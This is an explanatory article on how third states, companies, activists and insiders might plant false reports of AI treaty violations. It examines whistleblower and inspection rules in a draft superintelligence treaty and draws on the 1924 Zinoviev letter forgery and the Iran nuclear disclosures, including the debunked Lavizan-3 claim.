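# Who else would fake a report of an AI treaty violation: third states, companies, activists and insiders

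## What a report of an AI treaty violation would set in motion

An AI treaty is an agreement between states to limit what they, and the companies on their territory, may do with artificial intelligence, such as how much computing power they may use to train a single model or which lines of research they may pursue. No such treaty with any means of checking compliance is in force. People who draft these treaties expect the checking to rest partly on instruments, such as cameras and power meters in data centres, and partly on reports from employees who see a forbidden project from the inside. Employees may know things that satellites cannot photograph, but they may also lie, and so may people who pretend to be employees.

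Any serious AI treaty would have to bind the United States and China, and each has an obvious reason to accuse the other falsely. Third parties, meaning any other state, company, group or individual, have reasons too. A government outside the agreement may want it to collapse, a company may want inspectors in a competitor's data centre, and an employee may want money or revenge. A spoiler is someone who deliberately tries to make an agreement between others fail.

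An insider claim comes from someone who says they work, or used to work, in the organisation they accuse. A planted report is an allegation that its maker knows is false, or supports with evidence they know is fake, and places where someone will act on it. An interested allegation comes from someone who gains if others believe it, whether it is true, false or unproven. A motive to lie does not show that a claim is false. Competitors and hostile governments watch each other closely, so they are well placed to notice a real violation, and a treaty body that rejected every interested allegation would reject true ones too.

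Planted reports differ in form, timing and detectability. The form may be a document, a testimony, a leak to the press or a tip to a regulator. Timing is when the report appears relative to a decision it could affect. Detectability is how likely someone is to expose the fake, how soon, and by what kind of check. Many checks examine provenance, meaning who made a document or claim and whose hands it passed through. How much harm a fake can do before anyone exposes it depends on what its recipients must or may do when it arrives.

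### The talks between the United States and China

At present the recipients have no rules to follow. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The offer left out export controls on chips, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to the idea at their Washington summit a few days later. According to the White House fact sheet in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed to set up a channel for incidents. China's State Council confirmed both points in nearly the same words but kept the term AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater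 Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

The summit closed without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Roytburg (2026) noted at the time, in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, that Trump was rejecting AI guardrails in public while his officials discussed them in private. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent gave the dialogue modest aims in a speech on 10 November: to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before their release.

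Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the Chinese account of the meeting, Xi asked both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, but the account doesn't mention a military agreement (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, edited by Xiong, 2026). By 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

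None of this gives an insider anywhere to report to, since the alert channel would run between the two governments. It might still help against planted reports, because a government that heard an alarming story about the other side's laboratories could use the channel to ask about it. But neither government has promised to answer such questions, admit inspectors or protect informants.

### One insider claim under the fullest draft treaty

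Only drafts give an idea of how a treaty with those promises would treat a false claim. The fullest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote out the articles with a commentary on each. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

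The draft limits training by counting FLOP, the elementary arithmetic operations a computer performs. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone who owns more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, must keep them in a monitored facility; 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The verifier, the body or state that checks whether a party is complying, is a new Coalition Technical Body (CTB). The United States and China also run their own verification efforts. An Executive Council, initially made up of the same two states, governs the whole system.

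Suppose that this treaty is in force and the CTB receives an anonymous message. The sender claims to be a technician at a Chinese cloud company and says that the company is training a model past the limit on 1,000 H100s in an undeclared hall. Neither the technician nor the hall exists.

A false report would be more likely to succeed if it alleged about 1,000 chips, a number that is hard to rule out but still alarming. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and that intelligence services could probably locate one with 10,000. They call the prospects unclear at 1,000 chips and expect real difficulty below 100. A false claim about 100,000 chips would therefore be disproved quickly, because a site of that size has a conspicuous footprint and power draw, but nobody could rule out 1,000 chips from a distance. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips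 would need two years to reach the prohibited level, so 1,000 chips would need about twelve days. A false report of forbidden research would be even harder to check, since they acknowledge that some of that research might take only a few people and ordinary hardware.

A false report is easy to submit. Article X protects people who "in good faith" give the coalition, or any party to the treaty, "credible information" about a violation. The list begins with employees and contractors and ends with "other persons with material information", so nobody has to prove employment. The CTB must keep confidential channels, and the sender may remain anonymous. Good faith depends on what the sender believes, which the CTB can hardly examine when it does not know who the sender is. In practice, it can then judge only whether the content seems credible.

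The article also requires the CTB and the parties to protect the sender's identity, and makes unauthorised disclosure a violation of the treaty. Real whistleblowers need this rule because a government might imprison them. But it also obstructs the quickest check on an impostor, which is to ask the company whether it ever employed such a person.

A sender who gives a name can get more. Parties offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, along with travel documents and safe transit. Someone who badly wants to leave a country therefore has a reason to invent a violation. But the sender has to give a name and a work history, and a verifier can check both, so this kind of fake should be among the easier ones to expose. Scher and colleagues mention cash rewards as a possible addition, but note that governments may see them as payment for defection.

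Article X requires the CTB to pass everything it receives or generates to the United States and China, without filtering. An official who doubts the technician's story may add a note saying so, but the story still goes to Washington, where intelligence analysts judge it for themselves. It also goes to Beijing, even though China is the accused. That would be dangerous for a real technician, whom small details might identify, and Article X does not settle how to reconcile the duty to share everything with the duty to protect identities. Someone who invents a technician runs a much smaller risk, because the details lead to nobody. A faker could also bypass the CTB. Article X protects disclosures made to a single party, so the story could go straight to the government most inclined to believe it.

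Much of the information the system is meant to rely on would come from parties with a stake in the outcome. Scher and colleagues expect the parties' intelligence services to be a key source, and they cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. It demanded a special inspection in North Korea after states gave it intelligence about undeclared plutonium production. The accusation was correct, even though those states stood to gain from it.

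If Washington takes up the technician's story, the United States notifies China and informs the Council under Article XI. China must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within 5 days. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states up to 10 days to clarify. Scher and colleagues chose 5 because AI develops fast, and they think even 5 may be too many. A short deadline is reasonable when a training run could be over in twelve days, but it also helps whoever planted a false report. Chinese officials would have less than a week to show that a hall does not exist. Tracing where a document came from, or establishing that a supposed employee is fictitious, may well take longer.

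If the answer does not satisfy Washington, it can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a site suspected of a violation. Article X allows one on "credible information". The Council may ask for more information, propose an inspection or decide that nothing further is warranted. An inspection needs approval by consensus. After the Council calls for one, China has 24 hours to grant access. In that time, officials from another party may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles that leave it. The inspected state and the requesting state must both approve the inspectors, who may report to the Council only what bears on the treaty. A state can face at most 20 such inspections a year, though the Council can change that number by consensus.

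An inspection would show within a day that the invented hall didn't exist. A careful faker would therefore keep the location vague, but then the Council would have no site to inspect. Other fakers might want an inspection. A company that falsely reported a violation at a competitor's real data centre would bring foreign inspectors into the building and have vehicles searched at the gate. Even if the inspectors found nothing, the competitor would have lost time and revealed some of its affairs, and the inspection would have used one of the year's 20.

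China can also refuse an inspection. The Council acts by consensus, so its two founding members, China and the United States, can each lawfully block an inspection on their own soil. A state without a seat has no veto, so a false report against it would need to persuade only Washington and Beijing. A veto, however, looks like guilt. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a treaty could presume a violation when a party will not cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and could define the refusal itself as a procedural violation.

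An innocent state may still have good reason to refuse an inspection. Scher and colleagues accept that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres, including those that have nothing to do with AI. A spoiler who understood this would invent a training run at a real military data centre. The accused state would then probably refuse, no inspector would ever disprove the story, and the two main parties would trust each other less, which is all a spoiler needs. A dishonest competitor needs a site that inspectors can enter, so its report might be quite different from a spoiler's.

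The veto does not cover what may follow. If the Council determines that there was a violation, Article XI allows it to require extra monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include cyber operations to sabotage AI development, the seizure of chips and military attacks on AI hardware. Article XII also lets a single state take such actions where there is "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or imminently intends to. That paragraph does not list the Council's prior consent as a condition. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, milder measures come first, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The acting state must also publish a statement of its purpose and targets, and it must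 stop once the coalition has verified that the threat no longer exists. A state that never posed the threat would probably have to open its sites after all, while under attack, so that the coalition could verify this.

An anonymous message alone would be very unlikely to carry a government that far. A tip about 1,000 chips is weak evidence that anyone is about to build superintelligence, and a government would look for confirmation from satellites, intercepted communications or other informants. The danger is greater when suspicion already exists. A planted report could then give a government inclined to act the detail it wants to show its allies, a refused inspection would seem to confirm the report, and in an emergency the government could skip the milder measures. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement when a verification mechanism doubles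 as an enforcement tool, whereas Article XII lets a single party act first.

Articles X and XI set no penalty for a knowingly false report. A sender who lied did not act in good faith and so loses the treaty's protection against dismissal, prosecution and other retaliation. National courts could then punish a sender who was identified. The treaty's own sanctions apply to states that break the limits and to anyone who mistreats whistleblowers or reveals a protected identity. A state may also complain under Article XI about the misuse of Protective Actions, so a government that bombed a data centre because of a hoax would have to answer for it under the treaty.

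One argument for leaving out such a penalty is that it would frighten honest employees who have seen something odd but are unsure what it was, since an honest mistake can look much like a lie from the outside. Scher and colleagues modeled their challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a rule on abusive requests by states, but their Article X has no counterpart.

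### Channels for staff only

A treaty could instead make it harder for the invented technician to be heard. Baker and colleagues concentrate on rules for the use of thousands of AI chips over several months, and describe six largely independent layers of verification. The technical layers are security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors such as power meters. The other layers, which depend on people, are whistleblower programmes, interviews with personnel, and national intelligence work. The whistleblower programmes would be "narrowly scoped, non-public" and meant for staff, a much smaller group than the "other persons with material information" in Article X.

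Interviews narrow the group further, because verifiers approach the employees instead of waiting for a message. An outsider would find it hard to get into an in-person meeting between verifiers and a company's staff. An impostor would have to be on the payroll, or pass for someone who is, and then answer questions about the building, the shifts and their coworkers. A foreign intelligence service might manage to place or recruit such a person, but that takes far more effort than sending an email and leaves more traces. Routine meetings with many employees would also protect honest ones, since an invitation would not identify anyone as the person who talked.

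The technical layers would also help the verifier check a false claim about a declared data centre, by comparing it with chip logs, network records and power readings. They would be less useful against a claim about an undeclared data centre, which would have no monitoring instruments. Baker and colleagues judge whistleblower programmes to be relatively simple and ready to implement, but expect that states could circumvent the on-chip and off-chip layers until research has made substantial progress. A treaty signed in the next few years would therefore rely most on insiders during the period when the technical evidence for checking their reports was weakest.

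Restricting the channel to staff doesn't stop a real employee from lying, whether for money, out of anger or on behalf of someone else. Baker and colleagues designed the interviews to catch people who hide a violation. Interviewers would look for inconsistencies in their accounts and perhaps use better lie detection, which Baker and colleagues warn could be abused. Interviewers would need the same skills to catch an employee who invented a violation.

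## The Zinoviev letter and the Anglo-Soviet treaties, 1924

The closest precedent for a report planted to undermine a treaty is a forged letter that the Daily Mail published on 25 October 1924. It appeared to come from Grigori Zinoviev, head of the Communist International (Comintern), the body through which Moscow steered communist parties abroad. Britain and the Soviet Union had signed two treaties that August, which Parliament had not yet ratified. If genuine, the letter meant that Moscow was secretly doing what it had just promised not to do.

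### The treaties and the propaganda pledge

Britain's first Labour government took office as a minority in January 1924 under Ramsay MacDonald, who was both prime minister and foreign secretary. According to the University of Warwick's *Russia and the British voter*, MacDonald wanted the treaties to settle old disputes with Soviet Russia and reopen trade. One clause made British taxpayers guarantors of loans to the Soviet government. The Conservatives opposed the treaties, and a Liberal election leaflet called them "preposterous".

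In Article 16 of the General Treaty, each government promised to avoid any act, open or covert, that might endanger the other's peace or prosperity, and to restrain "all persons and organisations under their direct or indirect control", including any it funded. The Foreign Office's *Notes Exchanged on the occasion of the Resumption of Diplomatic Relations* (1930) reprints the article. The treaty was not yet in force in the autumn of 1924, but a 1921 trade agreement was. That agreement dealt with official propaganda, which included helping or encouraging propagandists abroad, according to the text in the treaty archive of the FCDO (formerly the Foreign Office).

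This pledge gave a forger two advantages. First, Moscow maintained that the Comintern was a separate body, and in October a Soviet official repeated that his government could not answer for the Comintern's executive, according to a press report in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers. Opponents of the treaties did not believe this, and a letter from the Comintern's head would seem to prove them right. Second, a government can break such a promise just by putting something in writing, which leaves no site to inspect, so the evidence would nearly always be a document or an informer.

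### An order in the accused party's own jargon

The letter, dated 15 September 1924 and marked "Very Secret", is addressed to the Central Committee of the Communist Party of Great Britain. In the text reproduced in Papers Past's *The Zinoviev Letter*, the writer begins by saying that Parliament will soon consider the treaties and that British communists must "strain every nerve" to get them ratified, working through sympathisers in the Labour Party. He argues that normal relations would do as much to revolutionise British workers as a successful rising, because Moscow could then spread Lenin's ideas more widely. He also asks for party cells in all army units, especially in large cities, and at munitions factories and stores. He says the party's "Military Section" should recruit trained soldiers who could one day direct a British Red Army.

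By making Zinoviev argue for ratification, the forger made the treaties part of the plot and made anyone who defended them look like Moscow's helper. The passage about soldiers would have been enough on its own to show bad faith. It was also well chosen, because in August MacDonald's government had dropped its prosecution of J. R. Campbell, a communist editor whose paper had urged soldiers not to fire on workers. On 8 October the government lost a vote in the Commons over the affair, which brought on a general election.

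The letter was convincing largely because it was ordinary. British Online Archives' *The substance of the "Zinoviev Letter" . . . was a gross forgery* (2024) quotes the historian Gill Bennett as saying that "Zinoviev wrote letters like this all the time". Bennett was chief historian of the Foreign Office from 1995 to 2005 and investigated the case for the government. The British Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6) had other messages from Zinoviev in its files, and their wording matched the letter's. But this was weak evidence that the letter was real, since the Comintern's speeches and articles were public and anybody could study their style.

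### From Riga to the Daily Mail

The letter reached the British through the SIS station in Riga, Latvia, which monitored Soviet Russia. Judd's *Fraud and forgery* reports that the station sent an English translation on 2 October, which arrived at headquarters on 9 October, the day after the government's defeat. According to a Washington Times (2018) review of Bennett's book on the affair, the supplier was an agent known as FR3/K, from a network that had produced Zinoviev letters before and whose reports had proved valid. Nobody in Britain is known to have seen an original.

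MacDonald gave the later dates to the House of Commons on 19 March 1928 (Hansard, 1928). The Foreign Office received the letter on 10 October. MacDonald was away campaigning and found it among his papers near Manchester late on the 15th. He wrote that the government should deal with it firmly and publish it, provided it was proved authentic. Officials drafted a protest to the Soviet government, and he returned a revised version that reached London on 24 October. That day the Foreign Office learned that the Daily Mail would print the letter the next morning. To avoid being accused of hiding the letter, officials sent the protest to Christian Rakovsky, the Soviet chargé d'affaires, and gave both documents to the press that night. MacDonald later called the sending of the protest a misunderstanding.

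The Mail's headline was "Civil War Plot by Socialists' Masters". Conservative politicians accused MacDonald of withholding the letter for weeks. Polling day was 29 October, which left four days for any denial to reach voters.

A forger in Riga or Berlin could hardly have planned for the election, because the letter left Riga six days before the vote that caused it. The letter opens with the ratification of the treaties, which Parliament was due to consider that autumn, so the treaties were probably the forger's target. People in London then chose when to publish the letter to suit the election. Anyone who tries to infer a faker's motive from the date a story breaks may find only the leaker's motive.

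Several people could have leaked the letter. The Mail's editor, Thomas Marlowe, said that he had received two copies from separate sources. In the 1928 debate Stanley Baldwin, by then the Conservative prime minister, read out a statement from a businessman who took the credit. Baldwin did not name him, but he was Donald im Thurn, a former officer of the domestic security service, MI5. Im Thurn said that an acquaintance in close touch with British communists had told him about the letter on 8 October and given him the full text the next morning. He said he had delayed publication until the informant, whose life was in danger, was safe. The story suited Baldwin because it cleared the civil service of the leak.

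Nobody has identified the informant. *The British Secret Service and Anglo-Soviet Relations in the 1920s Part I* (Andrew, 1977) records that im Thurn got £10,000 from Conservative Central Office, supposedly to compensate this person for fleeing to Argentina under a false name. Im Thurn also sought a knighthood. Andrew considers the Argentine story implausible. Yet protected reporting channels exist to serve frightened insiders who must stay anonymous, and from the outside an invented insider looks the same as a real one.

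### The checks

The letter went to the Foreign Office, Scotland Yard and the War Office with a covering note: "The authenticity of the document is undoubted." The Independent's *Official* reports that Bennett's 1999 inquiry found SIS had made no attempt to authenticate the letter when it arrived.

After the Foreign Office asked for assurance, Major Desmond Morton of SIS reported that a source inside the British Communist Party had confirmed the letter's arrival. This would have been an excellent check, because the confirmation came from the receiving end and did not depend on the agent in Riga. But Bennett judged that Morton's certification was "built on shaky ground". She found no evidence that he had spoken to the source, and could not confirm the claim in any other way. According to Spartacus Educational's *Zinoviev Letter*, Andrew later found that the informer, known as Finney, did write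 a report at the time, but that it did not mention a letter from Zinoviev.

The first official inquiry was a brief one by a committee of MacDonald's cabinet, which met on 4 November, after Labour had lost the election. Its report is included in The National Archives' *Cabinet committee statement on the authenticity of the Zinoviev letter* (1924). The ministers could not reach a conclusion. They noted that nobody in any department had seen the original and that people habitually passed off forgeries in Russian matters. Albert Inkpin, the secretary of the Communist Party, and Arthur MacManus, whose name is among the letter's signatures, both asked to give evidence. The committee decided to question only government departments, so it lost the chance to cross-examine the two men.

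Baldwin's new government set up its own committee, which decided that the letter was genuine. In 1927 the foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told the Commons that his government had two pieces of confirmatory evidence that its predecessor had lacked. He admitted that the cabinet had never had the original, but called the evidence "conclusive" and refused to show it to an impartial inquiry because publicity would deprive Britain of its sources (Hansard, *Zinovieff letter*).

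Baldwin revealed part of this evidence in 1928. According to British information, the Soviet foreign minister, Georgy Chicherin, had told colleagues that Zinoviev admitted writing the letter, and later that Inkpin had destroyed it. Andrew traces such accounts to reports that SIS obtained of Soviet cabinet meetings. Those reports would settle the question if they were accurate, but they came through the same service as the letter, and someone able to fake a Comintern order could also fake the minutes of a meeting. Moscow replied that Baldwin's references were "absolutely slanderous fabrications" and recalled that Britain had refused its offer of a commission to investigate the letter's origin (Auckland Star's *Baldwin Accused* (1928)).

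Zinoviev quickly denied signing the letter. According to a Reuters report in Papers Past, he said that he had been taking a cure at the spa town of Kislovodsk on 15 September and could not have signed anything, and that the British party had no military section. He added that the heading was wrong because the Comintern never officially called itself the "Third Communist International". The alibi is weak, since staff can send a letter in an absent man's name. The error in the title is better evidence of forgery, though a careless translator might have introduced it. In the 1928 debate, a Labour MP also pointed out that MacManus was in Russia at the time of the letter, living next door to Zinoviev, and could have carried any instructions home himself.

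Moscow's denials were weak evidence on their own. Andrew cites a British envoy's account of a Soviet Communist Party letter that the Finnish government intercepted in 1922. The Russians denied that it was authentic until an examination showed that it came from the same typewriter as several undoubtedly genuine circulars, and then they blamed the typist. That test required a typed original, whereas investigators of the Zinoviev letter in London had only an English translation, with no paper, typeface or signature to examine. The annexes of Bennett's study, which the Foreign Office published as *A most extraordinary and mysterious business*, include a Cyrillic text that SIS received on 12 December, three weeks after Britain had given up the treaties.

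A delegation from the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, went to Moscow to look for evidence. On 26 November it telegraphed that it was "absolutely satisfied that the document is a forgery", and in May 1925 it published a full report with copies of documents. The Times dismissed the conclusion. The delegates were probably right, but they were friendly to their hosts, who could have removed a real letter from the files before they arrived. The Labour Party asked for help from Foreign Office and Home Office officials, who might have supplied evidence from the British side. The government refused, calling the request "wholly without precedent".

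### Officials who wanted it to be true

Morton detested both the Bolsheviks and the Labour government, and Bennett thinks he may have welcomed the chance to harm them. In 1999 she said she doubted that Morton had thought the letter genuine, although he had treated it as such. By 2006, when she published a biography of him, she had found that he later covered up evidence of the forgery, but she still thought he might have believed in the letter at first. The Independent's *The truth about Churchill's spy chief and the Zinoviev Letter* presents the affair as a "dirty tricks" operation under Morton's control, which goes further than Bennett's own words in the article.

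Her 1999 study also weighs the case against J. D. Gregory, the Foreign Office official who signed the protest. Gregory had run up debts speculating in currencies and may have sold a copy of the letter to the Mail. A board of inquiry cleared him in 1928 of suspicions about the events of 24 and 25 October. Bennett doubts that he had a political motive, and finds one "much more readily" in Morton and in Joseph Ball, another intelligence officer close to the Conservative Party (FCDO Historians).

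These men may not have forged anything. But at each step from Riga to the newspapers, somebody passed the letter on with more confidence than the evidence justified. SIS declared its authenticity beyond doubt, the Foreign Office protested about it to a foreign government, and the public could then take the protest as further proof. Lord Haldane, a member of MacDonald's own cabinet, told an election meeting that the Foreign Office was right to treat the letter as genuine on balance. Yet the heads of the intelligence departments that received copies told MacDonald afterwards that they had thought it "tripe". Under the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues, an official could attach a note of doubt to a tip before passing it to governments. The notes on the Zinoviev letter expressed confidence instead, and they came from the people best placed to know how little anyone had checked.

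### Who wrote it

Bennett had access to British intelligence files and Moscow archives for her inquiry. She concluded that White Russians, the anti-Bolshevik émigrés who had left after the revolution, most likely wrote the letter. They were angry about the treaty and the loan, and they had a circle of experienced forgers with contacts in the West and in Moscow. She believes émigré intelligence circles probably ordered the letter from forgers in Berlin or the Baltic states, most likely in Riga. She thinks it unlikely that Zinoviev wrote it, because Moscow wanted the loan and was restraining its agitation in Britain. She also rejects the theory that British intelligence staff devised it as a plot against Labour.

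An exile group makes a dangerous forger because it knows the accused government's language, offices and habits, and has no embassy or trade to lose if someone exposes the fake. It can also find buyers. The Spectator Australia's *Did the notorious Zinoviev letter ever exist* (2018) describes a market in which fraudsters sold documents to any intelligence service or newspaper that would pay, while the Soviet regime sponsored forgeries of its own. A letter that served the émigrés' politics could therefore also have earned somebody money. MacDonald told the Commons that he had kept photographs of many such forgeries, and that even the obvious ones came to light only "after a more or less lengthy run".

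In her 2018 book, Bennett has a prime suspect but no conclusive proof. Alistair Lexden (2024), a Conservative peer and historian, quotes the passage that names Ivan Pokrovsky as the possible forger. Some SIS officers in Riga may have known that the letter was false. In 1967, the journalists Lewis Chester, Stephen Fay and Hugo Young had published a different account from the widow of Alexis Bellegarde, an émigré. She said that she had watched her husband and his associates forge the letter in Berlin after a request from someone in authority in London. But confessions have been common in this case. In 1928, Baldwin could name several men who had each told a detailed story of how he forged it. In *The enduring mystery of the Zinoviev Letter*, written for Engelsberg Ideas on the centenary, Bennett thought it unlikely that anyone could now establish the truth.

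### The treaties and the election

In November, Chamberlain told Rakovsky that the government could not recommend ratifying the General Treaty. He also said it had "no doubt whatever" that the letter was authentic, as The Spectator (1924) reported on the 29th. The treaty never came into force, but the forgery was not the only reason. The Conservatives had opposed the treaties from the start and would probably have dropped them anyway. Labour depended on Liberal votes, so it might not have got them through Parliament even if it had stayed in office.

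The letter gave the new government a public reason for a decision it wanted to make, and made that decision harder to revisit. Once ministers had told Moscow and Parliament that the letter was genuine, any serious inquiry could embarrass them. They maintained this for years, and the Soviet offer of a commission came to nothing.

Its effect on the vote is more doubtful. The Conservatives rose from 258 seats to 412 and the Liberals fell from 158 to 40. Labour lost 40 seats, but its share of the vote went up from 30.7 to 33.3 per cent, partly because it put up more candidates. The letter may have pushed frightened Liberal voters towards the Conservatives. Bennett argues that the Conservatives, reunited after a split over free trade, "were always going to win", and Baldwin said in 1928 that Labour had already lost by the time the letter came out. But Andrew writes that Labour's leaders remembered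 the campaign as going well until that Saturday morning. Bennett says that MacDonald did not blame the letter for the defeat, but by 1928 he was telling the Commons that it had played "a major part".

In December 1929, with Labour back in power, Britain and the Soviet Union resumed diplomatic relations and exchanged notes that put the propaganda pledge into effect, using the wording of Article 16. Arthur Henderson, who had been home secretary when the letter appeared, signed for Britain.

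## Outsiders and the Iran nuclear deal, 2002 to 2018

Investigators of the Zinoviev letter had only words to examine, but outsiders can check an accusation about a secret nuclear plant because it names a place, with an owner, a power supply and visitors. Between 2002 and 2018, opponents of an agreement with Iran made three accusations that governments had to take seriously. In 2002 an exile group exposed two nuclear sites that Iran had not declared. In 2015 the same group reported an underground plant that almost certainly did not exist. In 2018 Israel displayed Iranian files, stolen from a warehouse in Tehran, that appear to be genuine.

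The dispute with Iran was mainly about enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Slightly enriched uranium fuels power stations and highly enriched uranium makes bombs, and the same centrifuges can produce both. In July 2015 Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) reached a deal that limited enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The Americans wanted Iran to need at least a year to make enough material for one bomb. At a U.S. House hearing that February, Secretary of State John Kerry said that before an interim agreement slowed the programme, Iran had needed about two months. A hidden plant would make these estimates useless. Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman, told Kerry he was worried about how long it would take Iran to "sneak out".

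### The exiles' record

The National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI) is the political wing of the Mujahedin-e Khalq (MEK), which leftist students founded in 1965 to oppose the Shah, according to START's *Mujahedin-e Khalq (MEK) Narrative* (2015). The MEK later turned against the Islamic Republic and wants to overthrow it. The United States listed the MEK as a terrorist organisation until 2012. Any agreement that ended Iran's isolation would strengthen the government that the NCRI and MEK hoped to replace.

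Lopez recounts in *Iran Nuclear Weapons Program* that the NCRI held press conferences in Washington and Paris on 14 August 2002. It identified an enrichment site at Natanz and a heavy-water facility at Arak, which could have given Iran a second route to a bomb, through plutonium. In February 2003 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Natanz and saw a centrifuge plant under construction. Nobody was negotiating a nuclear deal with Iran in 2002, so the exiles could not have been trying to wreck one. Their disclosure helped start the dispute that the later deal was meant to settle.

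How the NCRI knew is uncertain. It credits the MEK's sources inside Iran, but The District Sentinel, a small Washington news outlet, repeated a common belief that the information came from Israeli spies. If so, a state with good intelligence made it public through exiles without attaching its own name, and the NCRI's success would be weak evidence of the quality of its own network.

The same question came up in July 2013, four weeks after Hassan Rouhani, who wanted to negotiate, won Iran's presidential election. The group announced a nuclear site under a mountain near Damavand, north-east of Tehran, and credited 50 sources in the regime, according to *Secret Nuclear Facility*, a summary from the United States Institute of Peace. Iran dismissed the story as lies. In *Nooks and Crannies in Iran*, Hibbs (2013) argued against rejecting the claim outright, since the group had been right before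 and Iran had a history of not declaring its sites. But he doubted that Iran would provoke the powers by equipping a new plant just then, and he noted that the group hadn't named a specific nuclear purpose for the tunnels.

Hibbs, a specialist in nuclear verification at the Carnegie Endowment, thought it more likely that foreign intelligence agencies had known about the site for some time. They might have leaked its existence through the exiles so that Iran could never use it for enrichment. On this reading, the tunnels were real, but the alarm was exaggerated and the information credited to insiders came at least partly from foreign spies.

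### Lavizan-3

On 24 February 2015, five weeks before the negotiators' deadline for a framework agreement, the NCRI's deputy director in Washington, Alireza Jafarzadeh, told reporters at the National Press Club that Iran was running a secret enrichment site called Lavizan-3 in the north-eastern suburbs of Tehran. AFP's *Iran opposition unveils secret Tehran nuclear site* (2015) records that he showed satellite images from Google Maps, which he said supported information from "highly placed sources". The Washington Times (2015) reported the claim that advanced centrifuges had been tested underground at the site since 2008. The insiders behind these claims were unnamed and spoke only through the exiles.

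The claim reached the Secretary of State within a day. At the House hearing on 25 February, Sherman reminded Kerry that the MEK "sometimes gives us accurate information" and had told the world about Iran's programme, and asked whether the coming agreement would let inspectors visit such places at short notice. Kerry said that the United States already had the facility on a list, but that "it has not been revealed yet as a nuclear facility", according to The Washington Times (2015). He promised that Iran would have to answer any questions about it before any agreement. The NCRI had offered no proof, as PBS noted, but a true disclosure from 2002 was enough to put the new claim on the negotiators' agenda.

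Jeffrey Lewis, who directs the East Asia programme at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, refuted the claim with colleagues using public information, as he describes in *Applying New Tools to Nonproliferation*. The exiles had named the company at the site, Matiran, and said that it made passports and identity cards above the secret halls. Matiran was a real company. Its employees had LinkedIn profiles, and its representatives went to trade conferences to meet foreign suppliers of document-printing technology.

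The exiles' images made the building easy to find. Google Earth had 30 pictures of it, including seven from 2004 to 2008, when Iran was supposedly digging. Builders of an underground hall normally dig a pit, build the hall in it and cover it over, as Iran did at Natanz. The pictures showed no such work, and no ventilation or power substation like those visible at Iran's underground plant at Fordow.

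Baxter (2015), then a doctoral student, also examined winter satellite images in *Background on False Lavizan-3 Story*, because warm air from an underground plant would melt the snow above its vents. He found no bare patches and no truck entrance, and he saw no vehicle on the grounds in over a dozen images from ten years. This is strong evidence against a production plant, which needs a lot of electricity and regular deliveries of uranium gas. It is weaker evidence against a small laboratory, and Baxter conceded that deliveries would be a different matter for an experimental facility. Since the NCRI had spoken of research as well as enrichment, satellite images alone could not settle the question.

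The group had more trouble with its claim that there were four narrow halls inside. Tamara Patton, a researcher who had built computer models of known centrifuge plants from photographs, could compare them with the exiles' plan. Besides centrifuges, such a plant needs room for equipment such as the autoclaves that heat canisters of uranium gas, so an enrichment facility would have been very hard to fit into the halls the group described.

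The NCRI also showed a photograph of a massive, lead-lined door, labelled as one of the doors installed in an underground hall at Lavizan-3. The lining would have been pointless, because uranium mainly gives off alpha particles, which a couple of sheets of paper can stop. The doors at Natanz look ordinary. Within about 30 hours, someone found the same picture on the website of Ganjineh Mehr Pars (GMP), an Iranian firm that makes heavy doors for bank vaults.

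In *Metadata*, Lewis explains how he traced the picture further. A digital photograph carries hidden information about the camera, the time and the software that processed it. This file contained no location, but it had the same encoding as GMP's promotional pictures and had gone through the same software. Lewis calls that link "far from definitive". He found stronger evidence by comparing the background with GMP's other photographs of its premises, and this comparison placed the door in a warehouse outside Tehran.

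The NCRI quickly replied in a statement, which the blogger warpony2310 (2015) reposted in *Iran regimes hysteric reaction to NCRI*. The group said it had always known that GMP was the manufacturer. According to the statement, a company called Kalaye Electric had ordered four doors in 2005, at about $30,000 each, and GMP had lowered them into the tunnel by crane. The NCRI also said that its sources had supplied the picture long before GMP put it online, and that the photographer had taken it at the workshop before delivery. This answered the charge that the group had copied the picture from a website. But it also meant that the photograph did not show the inside of Lavizan-3 and was no evidence of where the door was later installed.

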